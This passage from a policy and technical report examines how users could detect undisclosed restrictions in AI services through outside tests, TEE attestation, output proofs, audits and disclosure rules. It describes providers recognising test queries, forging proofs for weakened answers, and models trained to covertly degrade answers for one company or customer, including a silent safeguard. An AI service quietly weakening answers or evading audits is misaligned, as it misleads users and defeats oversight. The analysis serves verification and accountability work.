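All these calculations assume that the service treats the tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can compare incoming questions with a list of known tests. A dishonest reseller that recognized Miao and colleagues' 250 questions could send them to the real model for only a few cents. AI Watchman's requests would also be easy to spot, since its pages are public and each request starts with "repeat after me". Nobody has shown that OpenAI or DeepSeek treated these requests differently.

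Testers can make it harder for the provider to recognize a test by using ordinary accounts, rewording their questions and spreading them among normal requests. They can also keep the questions secret until the test is over. To show that they did not choose convenient questions afterwards, they can publish a commitment to the set beforehand and reveal the questions with the results. But the provider may keep a copy of the questions, so the next round needs new ones, which makes results harder to compare over time.

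A customer who suspects a restriction on their own account has an advantage over an outside auditor. They can resend questions from their normal work through that account and through another that the provider has no reason to connect with them. To hide the restriction, the provider would have to distinguish the test from the customer's usual business.

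## Can a provider prove that nothing else restricts the model?

Outside tests can find a hidden restriction, but no number of clean results can show that none exists. To show that, a provider has to account for everything that could have acted on a message. The best argument that this is possible combines encryption with attestation:

1. The user's software encrypts each message so that only the program in a TEE can read it.
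2. Software that cannot read a message cannot block or change it because of what it says.
3. That leaves the program in the TEE, and its measurement matches source code that anyone can read.
4. Reviewers have read all of that code, including the system prompt and any filters, and found only the declared restrictions.
5. So no undeclared restriction acted on the content of the message.

The same reasoning covers the answer if the TEE encrypts it before sending it back.

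The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true. Having to guess the subject of a restriction is a major weakness of outside testing. This argument avoids it because a reviewer can look for any code that blocks or rewrites text, whatever the subject. But it is hard to make all four statements true at once.

### What the attested program depends on

The first statement can be false because of the app on the user's device. A message is ordinary text until the app encrypts it, so an app written by the provider could block certain words or add a sentence to the message. Users can avoid this by encrypting messages with software they have checked or written themselves.

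It can also fail after the message reaches the TEE. If the attested program passes the message to an outside model, as the proof-of-guardrail prototype did, that model's provider can read and restrict it. Web search is a less obvious case, because the search terms leave the TEE even if the user's message stays there, and the search company can omit pages from the results. The model's reply might then be that nothing was found. A provider can limit this problem by fixing the list of outside addresses the program can contact in the measured code. Users would then know which services could have interfered, but not whether any did.

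The third statement is about files as well as code. A TEE measures what it loads at the start, but a large model's weights are often loaded later. The *Attestable Audits* prototype, for example, had to load the weights while the enclave was running, because the enclave's file system took up too much memory. The program in the enclave then hashed the weights and included the hash in its signed evidence.

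Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, fixes the weights earlier. Its tool, Modelwrap, downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model files. It hashes the files in blocks and combines those hashes until a single "root hash" is left. The TEE's operating system receives the root hash when it starts, so it can reject any block that doesn't match. Anyone can repeat the download and get the same root hash. With a closed model, outsiders could see that the hash hadn't changed, but they couldn't connect it to files they had examined.

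A correct hash of the weights doesn't prove that nothing else restricts the model if the program also accepts other files. Adapters and steering vectors are separate from the main weights, so they can change the model's answers without changing that hash. Reviewers have to find every place where the program reads outside data, then check that the program either records a hash of that data or cannot use it to change an answer.

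Settings raise a similar problem. Suppose the measured code contains two system prompts and uses the more cautious one for accounts marked "restricted". Reviewers can read both prompts and the rule for choosing between them, but the mark comes from the provider's customer database. A school and a newspaper could receive valid attestations for the same program and still get different answers. The provider could solve this by listing the settings in the signed record of each answer.

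A provider could also publish two versions of the program, one stricter than the other, and send some customers to the stricter one. Both versions would pass if the customer's software accepted anything in the public log, so the software should accept only one particular measurement.

The fourth statement may be the hardest to prove. A program that runs a language model relies on large libraries, and a few lines in any of them could change an answer. Reviewers can be fairly confident about a small gateway such as AEGIS, which only forwards messages, but much less confident about a complete chat service. Even a perfect review would not help if someone had compromised the TEE with a physical attack.

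### Restrictions that ignore what a message says

Encryption hides the text of a message, but the provider's ordinary servers still handle logins, payments and network traffic. These servers can refuse an account, or everyone in a particular country, without reading any messages. They can also reject messages that are too long or sent at certain times, such as on election night. A limit of 2,000 words would block many requests to summarise a court judgment, even without a rule about legal documents.

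The provider can also close an account later, perhaps because the customer posted a conversation in public or somebody complained. If the attested program reports flagged messages to the provider, a ban could depend on what the customer wrote in private, but reviewers could find the reporting code in the published source.

Users can usually notice these restrictions because a request fails or an answer never arrives. The provider's outside servers cannot quietly make the answer worse, because they cannot read or rewrite it. A provider that satisfies all four statements can therefore prove only that nothing undeclared changed the wording of an answer because of what the user wrote. That would be enough for a researcher who wants to rely on a calculation and trusts the model itself, but it would not help a journalist in a country that the service blocks.

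### Proving the answer instead of the program

A provider could also use a cryptographic proof to show that nothing altered an answer before it reached the user. The proof would show that a committed model, given a known system prompt and the user's message, produces exactly the answer the user received. Any interference that changed the answer would make the proof fail, so users do not need a list of everything that might have interfered. A second, undeclared classifier may still have read the answer, but it must have let the answer through unchanged.

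This can also show whether a filter or the model refused a request. If the provider can prove a refusal in the same way, it came from the model.

The argument works only if the proof covers the whole answer, and FlashProve's default proof does not. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve accepts a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply. A hidden output filter could therefore remove the last three paragraphs of an answer without making the proof fail. An optional setting checks every token but does not require each one to be the model's first choice, so a weakened answer made of plausible words might pass.

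Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token and the stopping rule. If the model chooses among tokens at random, Sable also proves that the model used a seed that was fixed in advance and depends on a number from the user's software. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, a proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

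Sable has two drawbacks for a commercial service. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models and auditors whom the provider already trusts with the weights. The provider also has to serve Sable's integer version of the model. In one test, that version's top choice of token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions.

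Song (2026) tries to avoid both drawbacks in *FlashProve-Next*. The provider runs its model normally and commits to its weights and hidden prompts. Users never see the prompts, but if the provider later swaps one, the evidence no longer matches the commitment. However, the commitment could have included a secret restriction from the start, and users would have no way to know.

Song's proofs check a random sample of the calculation and allow for rounding. By default, they guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, measured by cost, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The design is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, but it is much less suited to finding restrictions, because a provider that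 adds one may still run the full computation. Song acknowledges that the system may miss small changes to the output, and version 1 does not cover outside classifiers.

### Restrictions trained into the weights

Neither argument rules out restrictions trained into the model. A hash can show that a provider serves everyone the same weights, but not what the developer trained the model to refuse. Reviewers cannot read weights as they read code, because no single number represents a rule such as "avoid this subject". A developer could train a model to give worse advice whenever a message mentions a certain company. The model would have the same hash for every user, and its answers would pass every proof. If the system prompt included the customer's name, the developer could train the model to target one customer.

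An unchanging hash is still useful because it rules out restrictions that a provider switches on for only some people. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that changes made while a model runs are far easier to hide than changes to its training goals. A company can introduce and withdraw them quickly, and could aim them at a political party or a single person. A provider that has to use the same weights for everyone, with no adapters or steering vectors, cannot make such changes as easily.

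A fixed model also lets testers combine their results. If 30 universities each ask 100 different questions on one subject and the hash never changes, their results can be treated as one test of 3,000 questions. If the model refuses none of them, the universities can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about 0.1% of similar questions. Without a fixed hash, the provider might have changed the model between tests.

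A company's published training goals are weaker evidence. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so. Forethought argues that the original Fable 5 safeguards plausibly worked against this commitment. Training a model to be open about holding back gives users little protection if the provider can change the model afterwards.

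### Testing the model inside a TEE

Somebody therefore has to test what the weights do. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves. *Attestable Audits* addresses this by running the test in one TEE and including the result in the evidence that users later receive from a second TEE.

The design has an optional first stage for models too large for the test machine. The provider encrypts the full model and sends it to a TEE, which makes a smaller, quantised version and publishes the hashes of both. Outsiders can then confirm that the smaller model came from the full one.

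In the second stage, the provider sends the model to the TEE, and an auditor sends the test questions and scoring code. Both encrypt their material, so the auditor never sees the weights and the provider never sees the questions. A provider that knew the questions could train the model to pass. The TEE runs the test and produces one overall score. It then signs a record linking the score to the hashes of the model, questions and scoring code, and adds the record to a public log.

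The third stage is the live service. A new TEE fetches the test record from the log and includes it in its own attestation. The provider loads a model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the record. Each user then receives an answer with signed evidence that links the message, the answer, the model and the score.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, storing its weights in 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic chat. They repeated the tests outside an enclave and on an Nvidia L40S graphics chip.

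| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 400-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes in the enclave and about two seconds on the graphics chip. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure for the enclave is 21.7 times, but its prices give that ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a graphics chip. The researchers expect a version that uses a graphics chip with TEE support to cost as little as five times the normal price.

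The overhead is acceptable for a test that runs once per model but far too high for the live service, which makes the optional first stage attractive. A provider could test the small version and serve the full one. But the two versions scored differently on MMLU, and a refusal that is rare in one might be common in the other, so the test score is direct evidence only about the version tested.

### Why a passed benchmark can miss a restriction

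A narrow restriction would hardly affect an overall score. Suppose two of the 500 MMLU questions concern a subject that the developer has secretly trained the model to avoid. If the model refused both, its score would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. The standard error with 500 questions is about 2.2 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

The restriction could even raise the model's scores on some benchmarks. A model that refuses more requests tends to give fewer toxic answers, so refusing harmless questions about drugs or war could improve its toxicity score. Because the test questions are secret, users also cannot tell whether the auditor asked about the subject they care about.

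An auditor could test for this better by asking harmless questions on many subjects, counting refusals separately for each subject, and publishing all the counts. The auditor could also include pairs of questions that differ only in the name of a company or country, which would reveal unequal treatment that the total number of refusals might hide.

Even this test would not find a restriction with a trigger that the auditor never used, such as a particular customer's name.

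Cryptographic proofs can replace the TEE in this kind of test, as South and colleagues proposed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a provider can use one to show that a large language model's committed weights reach a claimed score on a given set of texts. The proof can also compare two versions of a model. The provider can see the texts, unlike in Attestable Audits, so it might train the model on them before committing to the weights.

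### The three methods named for Fable 5

Anthropic named three possible ways of weakening Fable 5's answers about frontier model development. Each acts on a different part of the service, which makes them a good test for these methods. Suppose a developer asks for help speeding up software that trains a language model across 1,000 chips, and the hidden safeguard activates. Anthropic could add an instruction to give only general advice, add a steering vector to the model's calculations, or switch on an adapter trained to write less effective code.

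The table shows whether each check would have exposed the change.

| Check | Changed prompt | Steering vector | Fine-tuned adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed prompt | Yes, if the signer is honest, the hash covers the final text and the user knows what that text should be | No, because the text stays the same | No, because the text stays the same |
| Open classifier | Only if Anthropic publishes the classifier that activates the safeguard | Only if Anthropic publishes that classifier | Only if Anthropic publishes that classifier |
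| Attested stack | Yes, if the measured code builds the prompt and accepts no unrecorded text | Yes, if the code that runs the model is public and loads no unrecorded files | Yes, if the signed record lists adapters as well as the main weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if every token has to match exactly and the user can check the declared prompt | Yes, if every token has to match exactly and the declared model includes no vector | Yes, if every token has to match exactly and the commitment includes no adapter |
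| Outside testing | Possibly, if the model repeats the added text or the tester has an unrestricted version for comparison | Possibly, with an unrestricted version for comparison | Possibly, with an unrestricted version for comparison |

With a published classifier, the developer could see that the request was of the kind that activates the safeguard, but not what Anthropic then did to the answer. Publishing the classifier would also make the safeguard easier to probe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly adjusts a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. Hiding the safeguard denies attackers that signal, but users also cannot report false alarms, and the company could widen the safeguard without anyone outside noticing.

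An attested stack would make that kind of widening harder to hide, because new code or a new classifier file would have a new hash. But public code would show only that the safeguard existed. The developer would need a signed record of the prompt, vectors and adapters used for this answer to learn whether the safeguard had affected it. Anthropic could provide that record without publishing the classifier's weights.

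The condition about exact tokens matters because a provider can create a proof after it has sent the answer. The provider could write a weakened answer with an altered model, then run the unaltered model over the same text to produce the evidence. Under an exact rule, the proof would fail at the first token that the unaltered model would not have produced. Under Song's default limits, the proof could still pass if fewer than half the tokens broke the rule. A weakened computer program might therefore pass, since it may share most of its tokens with the version the unaltered model would have written.

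*TOPLOC*, a check that needs less computation, has a similar weakness. The provider stores fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, using only 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, and a checker who has the weights repeats the calculations. In its developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. But a provider could weaken an answer first, then run the unaltered model over it to produce the fingerprints. To have Fable 5 checked this way, Anthropic would also have had to give the checker the model's weights.

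Of the five, only outside testing would have needed no help from Anthropic. The public had no unrestricted version to compare against, but a vetted partner with access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 could have used that model for the comparison, provided Mythos 5 did not also have the hidden safeguard.

Ordinary use would have been a less reliable way to detect the safeguard than a proper comparison. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter wrote, "I would not know without explicit notice". This is a single anecdote about a switch of model, but it suggests that even an expert could easily miss a weakened answer.

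Until providers can offer stronger evidence, Forethought suggests that they pledge not to use undisclosed changes that apply only under certain conditions. It also wants companies to disclose any such changes prominently. Providers could also publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves, not just the model. Outsiders could not verify the pledge or the spec, and Forethought calls the protection "rather weak", but an employee who discovered a hidden change would have a clear breach to report.

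## What providers offer and what rules require them to disclose

Customers who want evidence rather than a promise can already choose from several services that run models in attested hardware. The providers mostly aim to prove that nobody else can read a customer's messages. Customers learn little about filters from this, since a service can keep a question private and still refuse to answer it.

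### Services that run in attested hardware

Cohere's Model Vault, which gives each business customer a separate copy of a model, is one of the better documented services. Cohere says the encrypted version measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, the software that runs the model, the rules on which programs may start, and the GPU's firmware and drivers. It also says every answer comes with an attestation certificate. Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that Cohere charged nothing extra for encryption at its launch in September 2026.

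According to Cohere's documentation, the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it. At launch, however, Kerner reported that Cohere was still only planning to open-source the full serving stack. Customers should find the source for the version they use before relying on the documentation's claim. The attestation documentation doesn't mention content filters, and "policy" there means the list of acceptable measurements, not a usage policy.

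Apple, Google and Meta offer attested services to ordinary users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes its servers' software images, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple also makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a chosen server, which would hinder applying a special filter to that person. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's promise that "not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read them. Google made a similar promise about its own access when it announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

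Other services run open models. Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) describes a service that ran DeepSeek R1 and other models in TEEs. Customers could request evidence from Intel and NVIDIA, and software in the TEE signed the hashes of each request and answer. Because the weights are public, customers could also run the same model elsewhere and compare refusals.

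That comparison is even easier with a small service for a journal app, which jer and extro (2026) describe in *confidential processing*. The service hosts the same small model that customers with newer computers can run at home. Before sending anything, the app verifies evidence from the processor, the startup software and the GPU. The company builds the expected values into the app's open-source release, so it cannot change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

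TikTok has open-sourced its own system, Private Verifiable Compute. In *Private AI*, Sun and Guzzo (2026) describe it as private, anonymous and verifiable, but do not mention filters.

| Service | What the evidence covers | Who can check it | Public source code | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault | Processor, GPU and serving software | The customer, with Intel's help on Intel machines | Yes, according to Cohere, but Kerner reported it as a plan | Privacy |
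| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software | The user's device and researchers | Some components | Privacy |
| Phala | Processor, GPU, serving software, and hashes of requests and answers | The customer | The toolkit | Privacy and unaltered answers |
| The journal app's service | Processor, startup software and GPU | The customer's app | The app | Privacy |
| TikTok Private Verifiable Compute | The software in the TEE | Users and independent reviewers | Yes | Privacy and anonymity |

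These services mostly prove privacy, but if a filter is part of the measured software, the measurement covers it too. A company that already attests its service could tell customers a lot more just by stating which filters that software contains and where they are in the source code.

OpenAI may soon join them. On 25 November 2026 it began an alpha test of Private Inference with a small group of customers, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). The feature isolates customers' data while the model runs. OpenAI has not announced a price.

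Recent failures show that a TEE protects customers only if the provider uses it properly. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the reseller OpenRouter apparently disconnected Phala in November after a breach. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in software inside the TEE. Providers' claims can also be out of date. Phala's *Private Inference* page lists OpenRouter as a live partner, although OpenRouter has sent Phala no traffic since 11 November.

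### Anthropic's confidential inference design

*Confidential Inference Systems*, published by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, describes a design for running models in TEEs. It considers the interests of the model's owner, the user and the cloud company that runs the machines. The owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret, and the user wants to keep the messages and answers secret. A system can protect the owner's secrets, the user's or both.

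In a system that protects both, a request would go through these steps:

1. The hardware measures the software in the TEE and signs an attestation.
2. A key service checks the attestation and releases the decryption keys only to approved software.
3. The software decrypts the weights and the user's message inside the TEE and runs the model. If the GPU has no TEE of its own, the design extends the processor's protection to cover it.
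4. The software encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

The design requires that the model's owner be able to verify the software that handles the weights and audit where the weights go. Giving users the same ability for their own data is optional, and without it they have to trust both the model's owner and the cloud company. Anthropic could therefore use the design to protect Claude's weights from theft without giving its customers any new evidence.

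Even the optional audit is meant only to let users confirm that their data stays inside the system, is used solely to run the model, and is not logged or copied. A filter that read a question, weakened the answer and saved nothing might well pass. Users who cared about restrictions would have to check the same code for them separately.

Providers have their own reasons to build such systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a subpoena cannot force a provider to hand over messages it cannot read, and that stealing the weights would require breaking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the research organisation RAND's recommendation that companies use confidential computing for the weights of dangerous models. That recommendation calls for TEEs that resist physical attacks, which current chip makers do not promise. Still, if providers install the hardware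 to protect their weights, running a filter on it later will cost much less.

### Verification tools from the large clouds

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is in use. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, mostly from May 2026. All seven ways to restrict a model were in commercial use, but the seven ways to verify what a model did were much less advanced.

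| Verification tool | Who offered it | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Google, but not through its model API | Which software ran, if the customer sets up the service |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | Little, because the signatures mainly let the provider recognise its own text |
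| Reports of model evaluations | AWS, Google and OpenAI | What the report claims, since nobody signs the results |
| Links from answers to sources | All four | Which sources the model cites |
| Visible reasoning | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in different forms | What the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached the answer |

The first three tools would give outsiders the strongest evidence, but they are the ones customers of these model APIs could not get. Ansari attributes the lack of attested inference to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology.

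AWS, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer filters. AWS sells one that customers can configure, and OpenAI has a free moderation service that developers can call. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm, but not for its filters against child abuse material and personal information. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and reports refusals to the developer. Google also screens images sent to Claude models on its platform, using a classifier separate from Anthropic's filters. A customer who wanted a complete list of filters for those models would have to ask both companies.

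One author assigned most of the ratings. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five, so individual ratings could easily be off by one step. The documentation also predates Anthropic's FlashProve and OpenAI's test of Private Inference. But FlashProve is a prototype and Private Inference is open to only a few customers, so what providers offer overall has not changed much.

### What the disclosure rules cover

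US federal agencies have the most detailed rules for buyers. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply President Trump's order against "woke AI". Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to ask vendors for four things when they buy a language model:

- the acceptable use policy
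- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency can also choose to ask for the system prompt and the types of output that filters restrict. If a reseller supplies the model, the agency can ask which classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning and filters the reseller has added. The answers go to the agency, not the public. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as weights, and does not require anyone outside the agency to verify what vendors report.

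The Department of Energy (2026) has turned the memo into mandatory purchasing rules for the whole department. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend those contracts only where practicable, ideally before extending them. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

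The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the acceptable use policy, and to give it to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, on request. Companies that build a model into their own products also receive the use policy, but ordinary users have no right to these documents. The Act's lists of required documents do not mention system prompts or filters. For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe the system's architecture where applicable, which could include filters.

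The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office any specification of how a model should behave, including its system prompt and the topics it should refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined. The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but it does not have to check every disclosure.

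California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With each new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators helped assess those risks. They do not have to hire an auditor, and they can redact trade secrets. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about how they follow their plans. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

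| Rule | Usage policy | System prompt | Filters | Who receives the information | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memo | Required | Optional | Types of restricted output, optional | The agency buying the model | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Required | Not named | Not named | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Possible, at the Commission's choice |
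| EU code of practice | Covered by the Act | In any behaviour specification | Topics to refuse, in any behaviour specification | The AI Office | Possible, at the Commission's choice |
| California SB 53 | General restrictions on use | Not required | Only as part of risk plans | The public | Not required |

Anthropic's first system card for Claude Fable 5 described the hidden safeguard in general terms, which would probably have satisfied most of these rules. A federal agency could have asked which types of output Anthropic restricted, and an honest reply would have mentioned frontier model development. But none of the rules would have required Anthropic to tell a developer which answers it had weakened.

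### Terms a buyer could put in a contract

Buyers can ask for more than these rules require. The terms below run roughly from the cheapest for the provider to the most expensive.

| Term | Possible wording | Main cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Mark every answer that a filter blocked, shortened or weakened, or that another model wrote." | Passing on information it should already have |
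| Dated list of filters | "List every filter with its version and start date. No other filter may act on our messages." | Keeping the list accurate |
| Signed prompts | "For each answer, sign a hash of the full text the model received." | New software on every request |
| Attested filters | "Run the listed filters in a TEE and give us their signed measurements." | Special hardware, slower answers and a review of each update |
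| Independent audit | "Let an auditor inspect the live service twice a year without advance warning." | Expert time and access to secrets |

Notice should be the easiest term to obtain. Anthropic's API already labels refusals, and Anthropic and OpenAI are starting to share more safety alerts with business customers. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse, sends these customers the full alerts. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's new enterprise safeguards also send alerts straight to the customer, who keeps the data in their own cloud account. These alerts concern suspected misuse, so a buyer would still have to ask for notice of every changed answer. Individuals have less bargaining power, and Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

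Anthropic objects to visible safeguards because people can probe them. That objection is weaker when the customer is a business under contract, because the provider knows who the customer is and can suspend its access. For the most sensitive filters, the provider and the customer could agree to delay disclosure.

Providers usually publish descriptions of their filters that are less specific than a dated list. OpenAI's *keeping users safe in the age of ai* (2025) names a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and mentions a router for sensitive conversations. The company's voluntary report to the OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, refers to "classifiers, rules, content review systems". A customer could not tell from descriptions like these whether a filter had changed last week.

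The most valuable part of the list is the promise that no other filter applies, because the buyer can then enforce that claim. The provider's lawyers will probably resist it, since forgetting to list one minor component would breach the contract. They might accept it if the provider had a week to correct mistakes it reported itself. Buyers who use a reseller could borrow Vought's wording on added classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning and filters.

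Signed prompts matter most to customers who use a provider's app or a reseller. Developers who call a model directly write most of the prompt themselves, so the provider would only have to reveal what it adds. A provider might refuse to disclose its prompts because they contain trade secrets, but an auditor could read those parts instead. Signatures would also let an honest provider show that a reseller had added an offending instruction. Federal vendors have a further reason to disclose their prompts, because the ban on building partisan judgments into a model exempts judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user".

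Attested filters cost more, but Cohere's pricing suggests that the hardware is no longer the main obstacle for every provider. Some people at OpenAI are interested in the idea. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety guardrails as well as privacy. Urgent fixes are the harder problem, because each one changes the measurement, and customers' software would reject the new version. The contract could let that software accept emergency versions immediately, provided the company records them in a public log and explains them within a day.

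An independent audit is expensive because it takes a competent person a lot of time. Miller found that the only professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and the reseller Venice was a 2025 review of one shared component. Volunteers had read much of the code. One group noticed part of NEAR AI's weakness months before the attack but missed the steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in Venice's encryption.

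One shared audit would be more realistic than an audit for each customer, because providers will not want every customer's auditor looking at their weights and other customers' messages. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment at the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A similar team could check the list of filters against the live service and publish one report for all customers. Ansari notes that Anthropic already publishes certifications under SOC 2, a standard security audit, so adding filters to a regular audit might cost less than starting a new one.

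Large buyers have the best chance of getting these terms. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced its enterprise safeguards the same month, though the timing alone does not prove that those customers prompted the announcement.

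A single school has no such influence, but a group of schools could negotiate together, starting by asking for notice and the dated list. They could also follow Vought's advice and make disclosure a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if the provider breaks its promise to disclose and refuses to correct the breach.
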